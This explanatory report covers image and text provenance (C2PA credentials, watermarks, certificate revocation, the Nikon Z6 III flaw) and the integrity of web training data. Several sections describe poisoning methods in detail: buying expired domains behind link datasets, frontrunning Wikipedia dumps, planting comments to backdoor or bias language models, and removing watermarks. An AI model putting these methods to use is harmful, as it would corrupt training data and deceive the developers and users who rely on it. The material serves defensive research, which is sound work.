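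Most images on the web carry no Content Credentials. On 1 November 2026, IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) crawler sampled 7,350 images from 477 news sites and found a C2PA manifest in 0.54 percent of them, or about 40 images. Just under 10 percent had any IPTC metadata. The crawler takes the main picture from up to 20 recent articles per site, and its results don't show whether a publisher never embedded a record or a delivery service removed it. News publishers have more reason than most to care about provenance, so the share on the wider web may well be lower.

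The few manifests that survive are an odd selection. IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) lists the 15 that the crawler found in July among 6,845 images. Thirteen were valid, one belonged to an image that had changed after signing, and one had an expired certificate. OpenAI had signed six of the 15, and four were on IPTC's own website. Only two manifests failed, so at least four of OpenAI's six were valid. A developer who accepted every validly signed image in the hope of collecting photographs would have included those OpenAI images, unless the software also checked the manifests for a statement that a model made the image.

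CEPIC's *Only 3% of images published on the web have credit or copyright* (2018), which is still cited in this debate, reported an analysis by the image-protection company Imatag. The analysis predates C2PA and covers ordinary, unsigned metadata, so it doesn't show what share of images have credentials today. For editorial images alone, IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) recalculated its September results using Imatag's definition and found credit or copyright data in 7.7 percent, compared with Imatag's 8 percent in 2018. Among individual publishers, USA Today rose from 0 percent in 2019 to 95 percent, while The Washington Post fell from 31 percent to none.

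### Recovering a lost record

C2PA's remedy for stripping is a durable credential. The signer keeps the manifest in a repository, where software can find it again through a watermark or fingerprint. The validator then checks the file against the hash in the stored manifest. The resized screenshot fails this check, so the validator has to decide how far to trust a manifest that was found through a watermark but does not match the file.

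In a study for Microsoft, Young and colleagues considered media that a secure online service had generated and signed, with a manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint all linked to a stored record. They listed 60 combinations of results that the three checks could produce after various attacks and errors, and rated the confidence that each combination justified. Only 20 earned a high rating, and all 20 include an exact hash match. In 16, the manifest attached to the file passes by itself. In the other four, the attached manifest is missing or does not match the file, but the watermark leads to a stored manifest that does match.

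A watermark can therefore restore high confidence when someone has removed the manifest but left the image data unchanged. Most scraped pictures don't meet this condition because they have been resized or re-encoded. The flood picture's watermark could lead to the right record, but the match would have low confidence under the study's ratings because the hash no longer matches. A dataset builder could still ask the publisher named in the record for the original file.

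The study finds that fingerprints alone cannot give high confidence, and recommends them only for manual investigation. It gives its lowest rating even when a fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly. That seems too strict, since an exact match is equally good evidence however the software found the manifest. The stricter rating makes little difference to a scraped corpus, where few copies match exactly. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, which makes its researchers' doubts about what the technology can do more persuasive.

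Reading a watermark without the manifest can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to erase an insignificant detail from a genuine photograph. The tool accurately signs the result as AI-edited and adds its watermark. Software that reads only the watermark then reports the whole photograph as AI-made, and a developer who excludes AI images would discard it. The full manifest could show which region had changed and include a thumbnail of the original.

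A developer also needs access to the watermark detector, which its owner has good reason to restrict. An attacker with unlimited access can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the detector no longer responds. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that OpenAI kept its Sora detector for internal use. OpenAI has since paired its manifests with Google's SynthID watermark and a verification service for supported outputs, according to *Seeing Is No Longer Believing*. But a service for checking a few pictures is of limited use to a developer who has a billion to check, and the limits that slow down an attacker would also affect a crawler.

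AI editing damages watermarks more than ordinary processing does. Young and colleagues write that watermarks survive most data processing, but that skilled attackers can remove even the most robust ones. They cite methods, including the winning entry in a 2024 removal competition, that achieved near-perfect removal with little loss of quality. They also cite a 2025 paper in which editing with diffusion models defeated watermarks built to withstand conventional distortions. A diffusion model adds noise to a picture and then redraws it from what remains. This can erase the tiny pixel differences that formed the watermark while leaving the picture looking almost the same. A user who only asks for a different sky may therefore remove the watermark unintentionally. The Microsoft team did not measure how often a typical AI edit destroys a typical watermark.

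### Text without a file

Language models train mostly on text, and text copied from a website into a forum is just a series of characters, with no file to hold a manifest. Young and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that signed metadata worked only for text in structured formats such as PDF and Office documents. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026), dated 5 January, also includes a method for plain text. Version 2.4 defines three methods, and the software library *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* supports all of them.

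Web publishers put the manifest, or a link to it, in the page's HTML. For program code and similar formats, the author adds a marked block in a comment or header. In the example in writerslogic's *c2pa-structured-text*, the block contains the web address of a manifest stored elsewhere. For plain text, the software writes the manifest in invisible characters.

The invisible characters are variation selectors, part of Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. They normally set which form of the preceding character appears, such as a coloured or a black-and-white symbol. There are 256 of them, and a byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write any manifest as a string of selectors, one for each byte. The string survives ordinary copying and pasting. A 5,000-byte manifest adds 5,000 invisible characters, roughly as many as the visible ones in an 800-word article,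 and they take up almost 20 kilobytes in the usual encoding.

In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that the method breaks Unicode's rules for variation selectors. The C2PA specification itself reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible, according to the documentation of *c2pa_unstructured_text*, another software library.

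The plain-text method protects a whole article better than an excerpt. The invisible string sits in one place, so a reader who copies a paragraph from elsewhere in the article doesn't copy the manifest. A reader who copies a passage that includes the string also copies the manifest, but the hash no longer matches the shortened text. Any cleaning program that deletes invisible characters removes the manifest. With the HTML method, text extraction normally discards the manifest or the link. A developer can avoid this loss by validating the raw page before extraction and storing the result, but then has to keep that result attached to the text through every later step.

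C2PA also allows signers to keep manifests for text in an external repository. The crawler then has to find the right manifest, which is difficult once someone has shortened or paraphrased the text.

### Permission to train

A manifest can also carry the creator's terms. The Creator Assertions Working Group now maintains the statement on training and data mining, which covers four uses separately: data mining, running a model on the content, training a generative model, and training other models. The creator can mark each use as allowed, not allowed or constrained, and explain any constraint in words. The photographer could allow data mining of the flood picture but forbid generative training. The signature protects this statement from alteration, but the statement does not stop anyone from copying the picture. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *The three pillars of provenance that make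 up durable Content Credentials* makes only the modest claim that creators can "ask" AI models not to train on their work.

When the social network strips the manifest, it also removes the photographer's refusal, and someone who re-signs the screenshot could declare that training is allowed. Photographers can also state a data-mining preference in ordinary IPTC metadata, and some Chicago Tribune images began to include one in September 2026. That field is easier to change, and if the signer excluded the older metadata sections from the hash, someone could change a refusal to a permission without invalidating the C2PA signature.

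A watermark can restore a refusal if the developer checks for the watermark. The low confidence that Young and colleagues assign to altered copies matters less here than for a news photograph. A developer that wrongly honours a refusal loses one picture, but it may infringe someone's rights if it wrongly relies on a permission. A developer could therefore honour any refusal found through a watermark and require an exact hash match before relying on a permission. Fingerprints produce too many false matches to support this rule at web scale.

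### The privacy objection

WITNESS, a human rights organisation that supports people who film abuses, has warned that provenance systems can endanger their users. A recording's time and place help a court assess it, but they also help police find whoever filmed a beating. The World Privacy Forum is also concerned that products built on C2PA automatically generate and trace metadata that can include precise locations and details about creators.

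C2PA responds that adoption is voluntary and that creators should have control. Its specification strongly encourages software makers to let creators decide whether to include certain data. It also lets a later editor redact an assertion, leaving a declaration that something was removed. So the photographer can sign the flood picture without giving a name or location.

This answers only part of the objection. Encouragement does not oblige a manufacturer to offer the choice or to make privacy the default. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, an observer can link the pictures even when none includes a name. Durable credentials add another risk, because someone who strips the location from a file before sharing it may not realise that a watermark still leads to a repository copy that includes the location.

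Young and colleagues, citing WITNESS, note that people who record atrocities may have no access to provenance tools, and that viewers may come to distrust images without credentials as signed ones become common. A developer who admits only signed images would exclude unsigned recordings of atrocities from the corpus.

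## The Nikon camera that signed an AI image

A corpus that admits only signed images can still include false ones. In September 2025, the photographer Adam Horshack got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug piloting an airliner as its own photograph, without stealing a key or breaking any cryptography. The signature was genuine, and software that checks signatures accepted it.

### What went wrong in the camera

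Nikon had added Content Credentials to the Z6 III about three weeks earlier, in a firmware update on 27 August 2025. It aimed the feature mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work has to be trusted, and promised that users could prove a photo came from a Nikon camera (Nikon, 2025).

The fault lay in the multiple exposure mode, which merges separate shots into one picture. One of the shots could be a raw file already on the memory card, and the camera signed the merged picture without checking where that file came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) described the first test on 4 September. The stored file came from a second Z6 III that had no Content Credentials, and the new exposure added nothing visible. The Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker passed the merged picture.

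That test used a photo of a graphic on a screen. For the pug, Horshack converted an image from Google's Gemini into Nikon's raw format, so the camera signed a digital copy. The picture came out two-toned because he had not had time to write a proper colour conversion. His account appears in Nikon Rumors' *Nikon sent out a new notice informing users that all C2PA certificates*.

A forger can get a similar result from a camera with no fault by photographing a good print or a sharp screen. The signature is still accurate, because the camera did take the picture. Sony says its *Camera Authenticity Solution* counters this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. The check covers only still images, and it would not help if the camera also signed stored files of unknown origin.

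### Revocation that the checking tools ignored

Nikon confirmed the fault on 4 September and suspended the service, which stopped new certificates from reaching cameras. But a camera that already had a certificate could go on signing as long as its owner did not connect it to Nikon's cloud service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon's *New Setup Menu Item*, a page of the camera's manual, warns that an unconnected camera will still display a revoked certificate as valid.

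Nikon then emailed its registered users that the certificates already on cameras "will be invalidated" and that the credentials on the affected images could no longer serve as proof of provenance. PetaPixel reported on 22 September that the email had gone out late the previous week. Accounts differ on when the revocation took effect. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* dates it to November 2025. Nikon's email gives no date, but the PetaPixel report says Horshack's images already failed when he forced a checking tool to look up the certificate's status, so his camera's certificate must have been revoked by 22 September. The white paper, dated 23 April 2026, also describes a test "over six months" after the revocation, which fits September but not November.

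Horshack had to force the lookup because the available tools skipped it by default. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to change that default, and told PetaPixel that Nikon had done everything it could. In *c2pa 0.85.2*, the open-source C2PA library code published on docs.rs, the online lookup still depends on a policy setting.

Months after the revocation, Adobe's Inspect reported the AI image's signature as valid, while another validator, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. Neither showed that the certificate had been revoked. A developer who accepted any image with a valid credential would have accepted this one using Inspect and rejected it using Verifieddit.

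The service has been off for more than a year. Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026 that it was still disabled. The same site's *Nikon Z6III firmware update version 2.01 released* (2026) lists the changes in October's firmware and does not mention a repair to the service.

### A security analysis of the standard

The Nikon image is one example in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, an analysis by Enis Golaszewski of the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and ten colleagues, one of them from the NSA. The paper examines version 2.2 of the C2PA specification, several validators and the programme that certifies products as conforming. The team's April 2026 summary extends the criticism to versions 2.3 and 2.4.

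The formal part of *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* treats C2PA as a protocol, a fixed exchange of messages between a camera, a time-stamping authority and a validator. In this kind of analysis, researchers describe each message precisely, assume that an attacker can intercept or replace it, and work out every essentially different way the exchange can end. The paper found that the camera and the validator always agree on the assertions in a signed claim but may disagree about its timestamp.

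The disagreement is possible because the camera signs the claim before the authority timestamps the signature. Nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so someone can replace it. The team did this to an image, and validators displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

An attacker can make a genuine signature from 2024 look like one from 2026, but cannot make a new signature look old unless an authority backdates timestamps or a validator accepts them from anyone. An honest authority uses its own clock, so an attacker who asks for a new timestamp today gets today's date. A developer who relies on early dates to rule out AI-generated images could therefore lose good files to this attack, but would not admit bad ones.

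Revocation is the more serious weakness. The specification makes it optional to check whether a certificate has been revoked, because the permitted method involves querying the certificate authority about one certificate at a time, which can reveal whose files someone is examining. The team would prefer revocation lists, which C2PA forbids. A validator downloads the whole list and searches it locally, so the authority does not learn which certificate was checked. A developer with a large corpus could also check millions of files against one download.

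The team concludes that C2PA achieves none of its security goals, not even detecting changes to a record. That sounds stronger than the formal result, and in a February 2026 talk the same researchers had said that C2PA makes assertions tamper-evident. The two statements are compatible if the earlier one assumes that the key is still secret. A thief who has the key can alter a record and sign it again, and a validator that ignores revocation will accept the new version.

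Other failures don't require a stolen key. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photo's location in a part of the file that the signature's hash doesn't cover. The researchers changed the location in one picture, and a conforming validator displayed the false place without a warning. A filter that accepts any valid credential would admit the picture with its false location, which matters if the developer is training a model to recognise places. The developer can avoid this by using only the metadata in the signed assertions.

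Conforming validators can also contradict each other about whether an image is AI-generated. The team blames several features of the system, including claims that do not state which version of the specification they follow and rules that let validators ignore malformed fields. Certification does not rule out these contradictions, since it relies largely on companies' reports about their own products and involves no inspection of the code. Two developers who apply the same rule to the same crawl could end up with different corpora, so each should record the validator, version and settings it used.

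Some authentic files stop validating just because time passes. An image from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed validation in January 2025 and failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team attributes such failures partly to expired certificates, and points out that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. A developer who validated the image on arrival in January 2025 would have kept it in a training corpus, but would have thrown it out if they had waited a year to validate the finished corpus.

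C2PA does not appear to have responded directly to the analysis. C2PA (2025) had already cautioned that Content Credentials are not a cure-all. Its position that a valid record does not establish that the content is true covers part of the Nikon case, but not a validator that accepts a key after the camera maker has withdrawn it.

The team says that some of its suggestions were adopted in version 2.3 of the specification, from January 2026, and in the Pixel 10 Pro, but that version 2.4, from April, addressed none of its remaining concerns. C2PA's summary of version 2.3 lists live video, more file types, and more specific descriptions of edits such as resizing and redaction. These additions are useful, but they do not require revocation checks.

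### A valid record and a watermark that contradicts it

A signed record can also mislead by leaving something out. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) generated 500 images with the model Stable Diffusion XL and added an invisible watermark to each with Meta's Pixel Seal. They then signed the same images with two manifests. One recorded that a model had created the image. The other recorded only an edit in a program called "PhotoEditor/2.0" and omitted the source-type field. C2PA does not require signers to disclose that an image came from a model, so the second manifest broke no rule.

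The team submitted the same image to the Content Credentials Verify website twice, once with each manifest. The site labeled it AI-generated with the first manifest and human-edited with the second. Its only warning was about the certificate, which the researchers had issued to themselves. The site did not check for the watermark, which would have contradicted the second manifest.

As a remedy, the researchers propose checking both the manifest and the watermark and comparing the results. Pixel Seal hides 256 bits in an image, and the researchers counted the watermark as present if the detector recovered at least 75 percent of them. Unmarked images averaged 50.2 percent, about what guessing would give, and marked ones averaged 99.9 percent. No marked image fell below 90 percent, even after compression, cropping or a simulated screenshot. The joint check made no mistakes across 3,500 test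 files, including all 2,000 whose manifest hid the AI origin shown by the watermark.

Chance matches would not be a problem at the scale of a crawl. If an unmarked image yields 256 random bits, the probability that at least 192 match the expected pattern is below one in a quadrillion, far lower than for the fingerprints that produce false matches in a large search. But the perfect score depended heavily on the set-up. The researchers knew the hidden pattern, used a single robust watermark, and applied the distortions before signing. They also tested no genuine photographs, so the experiment does not measure how often the check would wrongly flag one, for instance after an AI tool has retouched a small detail, as in the attack Microsoft's researchers described.

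A developer who wants photographs might accept every image with a valid credential and no statement of AI origin. That rule would admit the misleading files if they were signed with a trusted certificate. Nemecek and colleagues argue that someone could make such files with ordinary software by opening an AI image in Photoshop, editing it lightly and exporting it with a valid record of the edit, but they did not test this.

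Requiring a signed statement that a camera captured the image would be safer, because it would exclude files whose signer left out the origin. The pug image would still pass, because its record named a camera. A watermark check might have caught it if Gemini had marked the original and the mark had survived Horshack's conversion.

### A key revoked after a million files

Suppose a developer has accepted a million photographs that a news agency signed with one key. On 1 September 2026 the agency discovers that an intruder copied the key, and its investigators establish that the theft happened no earlier than 10 June. The certificate authority revokes the key's certificate. If the developer's software ignores the revocation, it keeps any photographs the intruder forged, but if it rejects everything signed with the key, it discards the whole million, most of which are genuine.

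The developer can use timestamps to sort the files. Suppose 700,000 of the signatures have trusted timestamps from before 10 June. The developer can keep those files, because the intruder did not yet have the key. Another 100,000 have later timestamps, and the developer cannot tell the agency's work from the intruder's by the signatures alone. The remaining 200,000 have no timestamp, and nothing else in the files reliably shows when they were signed.

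The developer may have its own evidence for some of that last group. If it computed a Merkle root over the signed files it held on 1 March and had the root timestamped, every file under that root, including its signature, existed before the theft. If 150,000 of the undated files were in the March collection, the developer can keep 850,000 files in all and set another 150,000 aside until the agency has compared them with its archive. A standard validator would still reject the 150,000 files from the March collection because their manifests contain no timestamps. The developer therefore has to keep the March evidence and apply it separately.

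The March root also protects against replaced timestamps. If someone swaps a file's February timestamp for one from July, the file moves from the trusted group to the doubtful one, but a copy in the March collection shows that the signature is older. The root doesn't help if the date of the theft is uncertain. If the investigators had known only that the intruder was in the network at some point after 1 January, a file dated 1 March could have been a forgery, and the developer could have kept only files with evidence from before January.

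C2PA's security guidance describes the same principle, that timestamps should allow a revocation to affect only some of a key's signatures. This matters even when nobody has stolen a key. According to Nikon's manual, deleting a certificate from a camera and importing a new one revokes the old one, and restoring the camera's default settings also deletes the certificate. Pictures signed earlier are still genuine, so the developer needs to know why and from what date a certificate was revoked. The developer also has to repeat the check after admitting a file, because the key that signed a file accepted in May may be revoked in September.

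US officials' December 2026 advice to move faster to new cryptography applies to this evidence too, including the timestamp on the March root.

For the Z6 III, however, timestamps could not have separated good files from bad, because the firmware had the fault from the day the service opened. Nikon therefore invalidated every certificate it had issued, including those of photographers who had never misused the camera. A developer who had accepted their pictures as training data would have to drop them or ask each photographer for other evidence, such as the original raw file.

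## Web datasets distributed as lists of links

A developer that keeps the photographs in its corpus can check them again when a camera maker revokes a certificate. But the largest public image datasets contain only links and captions, not the photographs themselves. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the publisher selected them, and by then a link may lead to a different picture.

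### Links instead of pictures

The best-known example is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022 with 5.8 billion links. LAION took image links from Common Crawl along with their alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to pictures for blind readers. It then downloaded the pictures and used a model to score how well each one matched its text. In *Questions, answered*, LAION calls its datasets "simply indexes to the internet" and says it discarded the photos after scoring them.

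The usual reasons for publishing links are that storing the pictures would take several hundred terabytes and that republishing them could infringe copyright or privacy, according to Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. *LAION-5B* (2022) says links also benefit people who appear in the pictures, because a picture automatically drops out of the dataset if the website deletes it. But the deletion only affects later downloads, not copies that people already have. It also leaves the work of getting a picture deleted to the person affected. When someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a LAION author replied that the hosting website was responsible, according to Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*.

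CommonPool, which the academic project DataComp released in April 2023, is larger still, with 12.8 billion pairs of links and captions. The links come from web snapshots made between 2014 and 2022, so some were about nine years old at release. Hong and colleagues report 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets. Each user receives a table of links and captions and a program that downloads the pictures from the web.

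Many of those crawls fail in part. *Theia* (2026) sought 100,000 pictures from Incidents1M, a set of links to photographs of disasters and accidents. Its downloader replaced each dead link with another from the 1.7 million remaining, and guarded against error pages saved under image filenames. A second team running the same program a year later would get a different 100,000, although both could truthfully say they used Incidents1M. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sampled 10,000 pairs from a later LAION release after sending requests to check that each file was still available. Such requests return no content, so they can detect dead links but not changed pictures.

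### Changed content behind old links

Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that an outsider could exploit this. Suppose a dataset has 3,000 links to pictures on a garden centre's website, and the centre closes and stops paying for its domain name. Whoever buys the name can serve any pictures they like at those links. The captions are stored in the dataset, so a user's program will pair the new pictures with the old captions, such as "red tulips". The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the user see different content at the same address.

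To measure how exposed each of ten datasets was, they looked up every domain in May and again in August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains a registrar was offering for sale. Five of the ten datasets appear below.

| Dataset | Released | Links (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 |
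|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en (English part of LAION-5B) | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| PubFig (faces of public figures) | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% |

Older datasets tend to be more exposed, but new ones are vulnerable too. Collecting the links for COYO-700M took nearly a year, so on the day it came out, about 0.1 percent of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could buy for under $1,000. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of the pictures in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, which is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M.

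The attack affects only people who download a dataset after an attacker buys its expired domains, so the researchers tested whether people were still downloading the datasets. They bought six expired domains for each dataset, answered every request with "not found", and logged who sent it. They counted a download only if a single IP address requested at least 90 percent of the dataset's links on those domains and those links made up at least half of that address's requests to the domains. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

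They also tested whether so few pictures could affect a model. On their own computers, they replaced 1,000 pictures in LAION-400M, about one in 400,000, without changing any captions, and trained an image model on the result. In 60 percent of attempts, the model misclassified a picture they had chosen in advance. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 percent of the time.

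They found no sign that anyone had carried out this attack in practice. They searched CC-3M for domains that had changed hands and now returned different pictures, and found one, whose new owner was serving advertisements. A partial search of LAION-400M found nothing malicious. The original files for LAION-400M no longer existed, so that search compared numerical summaries of the pictures, which an attacker might be able to imitate.

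### A hash for each link

The proposed defence is for the maintainer to compute a cryptographic hash of each picture when first collecting it, and to publish the hash beside the link. The user's program later hashes whatever the link returns and discards the file if the two hashes differ. The buyer of the garden centre's domain can still serve a different picture, but programs that check the hash will reject it.

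The check also discards many harmless pictures. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of CC-3M with what the same links returned in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hash. The other 1.8 million had changed, which can happen when a website re-encodes or resizes a picture or replaces it with a sharper version. A user who enforced the hashes would lose 62 percent of the pictures that were still available. The loss is unlikely to be random, since busy commercial sites routinely re-encode their pictures and unmaintained sites don't.

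Checking images against perceptual hashes, which are fingerprints that near copies share, would keep most of those pictures. COYO-700M came with such hashes. But an attacker can exploit the tolerance that admits a resized picture. Because the formula is public, an attacker can adjust a harmful picture on their own computer until its fingerprint is close enough to the original's before putting it online. Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attack. The hashes are still good at catching accidents, such as a link that now returns a "page not found" picture.

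In the search for real attacks on CC-3M, only three domains with more than ten pictures had both a new purchase date and pictures that failed the cryptographic check. One belonged to the advertiser, and the other two had lapsed and gone back to their owners. As a compromise, a user could accept a changed picture with a matching fingerprint if its domain had never lapsed, and require an exact match if it had. This would probably recover much of the 1.8 million. It would not stop a hacker who breaks into a website or an owner who turns hostile, and registration records are not always complete.

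### Adoption since 2023

Hashes help only if someone checks them. The face datasets PubFig and FaceScrub had included hashes for years, but when Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download programs for each, only one per dataset could verify them. For the larger datasets, about three quarters of the requests they logged came from a single program, img2dataset, so they added an option to it that checks SHA-256 hashes. Six datasets, four of them from LAION, are now published with such hashes. According to Hong and colleagues, CommonPool's table also has an image hash. But three large collections released after the first version of Carlini's paper, including OBELISC and the image links of Falcon RefinedWeb, had no hashes.

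LAION (2024) confirms that it computed hashes for LAION-5B in early 2023 because of this research. Before that, it had published hashes of the links and captions only, which do not protect the pictures. LAION had collected the links by September 2022 and discarded the pictures, so the new hashes presumably describe what the links returned some months later. Many pictures could have changed in that time. Carlini and colleagues found that by April 2022, 175 million of LAION-400M's pictures differed at least slightly from the versions released in November 2021. If someone had bought a domain and replaced its pictures before LAION computed the hashes, the hashes would match the replacements.

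LAION's account describes MD5 hashes, an old type for which anyone can construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker still cannot create a file that matches the hash of a stranger's photograph, but could have prepared a harmless image and a harmful one with the same hash, then swapped them after LAION had hashed the harmless one. The SHA-256 hashes that LAION also publishes don't have this weakness.

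Some publishers avoid links. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) presents a dataset whose maintainers store copies of all the pictures, which they can do because they understand the pictures to be in the public domain. This also spares the original hosts, often museums and libraries, from serving every new user. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a set of photographs of dog droppings, is distributed through networks that derive a file's address from a hash of its content. Any change to the file changes the address, so a paper that cites the address identifies one exact version. Neither approach helps with billions of copyrighted pictures that the maintainer may not copy.

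Users also have to trust the maintainer's list. A dishonest maintainer, or someone who broke into the server, could give one user a different list from the one everyone else gets. Carlini and colleagues suggest public logs, like the ones that record website certificates, where users could confirm that they had all received the same links, captions and hashes.

### What a crawler can prove about a page

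A matching hash shows that the user has the file the maintainer hashed, but not that the website named in the link ever served that file, because the maintainer could have fabricated it. A developer may need better evidence, for instance in a lawsuit over whether a website offered a text under a free licence in May 2026.

Most pages travel over an encrypted connection (HTTPS), but a recording of that connection can't prove to a third party what a page contained. At the start of the connection, the server proves its identity by signing part of the opening exchange with its private key. The server and the crawler then agree on secret session keys, and every block of data that follows carries a short authentication code computed with those keys. The crawler's operator can be sure that the page came from the server, because only the server and the crawler have the keys and the crawler didn't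 write the page. But the operator could have used the same keys to compute valid codes for a fabricated page, so the codes can't convince anyone else. The server's signature covers only the opening exchange, so it proves that the connection took place but not what the page contained.

The website could solve this by signing the page. One format for this is the signed exchange, which Google added to Chrome in 2019. The publisher signs the content together with its address. Each signature is valid for at most seven days, so a crawler that wants lasting evidence should obtain a trusted timestamp before the signature expires. This is the strongest evidence available, because the publisher cannot later deny having signed the page. But most websites don't sign their pages, and a crawler cannot make them. Someone who buys an expired domain could also get a certificate and sign pages from that domain.

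A notarised connection works without the website's cooperation. In the TLSNotary method, the crawler and a third party, the notary, each hold half of the session keys, so the crawler cannot compute authentication codes alone. When the encrypted page arrives, the crawler must commit to what it received before the notary releases its half. The notary then signs the commitment without having seen the page. Anyone who trusts the notary not to conspire with the crawler can rely on the signed commitment. The method requires a complicated joint calculation, which can use far more data traffic than the page itself. If it took 10 megabytes a page, a billion pages would need 10 petabytes, so the method suits a few hundred disputed pages better than a whole crawl.

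Timestamping an archive takes much less work. A crawler needs only one timestamp a night, on the Merkle root of everything it fetched. This proves that the crawler had those bytes by that date, but not that any server sent them. If the timestamp predates a lawsuit, it still rules out that the developer altered the archived licence notice after the suit began. The evidence is more convincing if an archive with no stake in the case, such as Common Crawl, made the copy.

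A developer can also compare its copy with those of independent crawlers. If several unrelated organisations fetched the same article in the same month, all of them would have to be lying for the copy to be fabricated. Their files rarely match byte for byte, because pages contain changing advertisements and session codes, so the comparison has to use the extracted text and allow for small differences. Matching copies are also weak evidence of who controlled the website. If every crawler visited after the domain was sold, their copies would all contain the new owner's substitute for the original article.

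Some servers deliberately send crawlers different content from what human readers see. Even a signed or notarised copy then accurately records a page meant only for machines. For a large corpus, it would be sensible to timestamp everything, compare a sample with an outside archive, and reserve notarised connections for pages whose terms are likely to be disputed.

### Accurate hashes of bad content

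All of these methods can establish what a crawler received, but not whether the content was reliable. Wikipedia, for example, forbids crawling its live site, so developers train on the complete copies that it publishes on a regular schedule. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but any that is present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues found that Wikipedia copied its articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could make an edit shortly before an article was copied, which they call frontrunning. The hash of the published copy would still be correct, and everyone who downloaded that copy would receive the attacker's false text.

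They estimated the attack's success from 18 months of public editing records, without making any edits themselves. The estimate combined the error in their timing predictions with how long volunteers took to undo edits. They calculated that an attacker could get false text into 6.5 percent of English articles, and into 0.95 to 25.3 percent of articles in 35 other languages. These figures are upper limits, since Wikipedia would block an account that tried this on thousands of articles, but even a tiny fraction of these percentages would be more than earlier poisoning experiments had needed.

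If Wikipedia copied articles in random order over 24 hours, attackers could no longer predict when a given article would be copied, and volunteers would catch a randomly timed bad edit before the copy for about 90 percent of articles. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply any corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. Volunteers undo 50 percent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 percent within a day. Neither measure helps against a plausible falsehood that nobody notices.

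In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (July 2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues studied the comment sections of ordinary websites, where strangers can often post without an account. They scanned 181,857 pages from a recent Common Crawl release and detected comments on 3.4 percent. To avoid harming real websites, they worked on saved copies, replaced existing comments with short questions and answers, and ran the pages through the open software that prepares data for the Olmo language models.

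The text extractor kept 71.9 percent of the planted comments. Of the pages with those comments, 5.5 percent then passed the rules for format, language and quality. Multiplying the three shares (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives an estimated 0.13 percent chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data. Graf and colleagues cite earlier research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. At 0.13 percent, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of them without a comment section, to place that many. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. Advertisements also put strangers' text on a page, but that text is missing from the code that Common Crawl saves, so it does not reach the training data.

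The 0.13 percent estimate may be too high because the researchers could not see spam filters, moderators or other protections on the live sites. The pages also came from an existing crawl, so the estimate appears to leave out the chance that no crawler returns after the comment is posted. Other developers' filters may be stricter or looser than the one tested.

In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models on data that included text promoting one brand over another. When this text made up 0.001 percent of the training data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the promoted brand in 63.7 percent of test questions, compared with 52.5 percent without the planted text. After the usual training to follow instructions, the gap shrank to 2.3 percentage points. The researchers chose the amount of planted text themselves, so the experiment does not measure the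 effect of an actual comment campaign.

Signing pages would not solve the comment problem, because a newspaper that signs an article page also signs the comments below it. Graf and colleagues propose that extraction software treat comments separately from the main text, or flag text that appeared on a page between two crawls. A lineage record would therefore have to identify which part of the page each passage came from, not just the page's address.

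Some website owners now deliberately feed crawlers nonsense. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, November 2026) traced the output of three tools that do this. One, Nepenthes, is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of linked pages filled with random but grammatical-looking text, mainly to waste their time. Another, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors, which website owners can pass on to AI crawlers.

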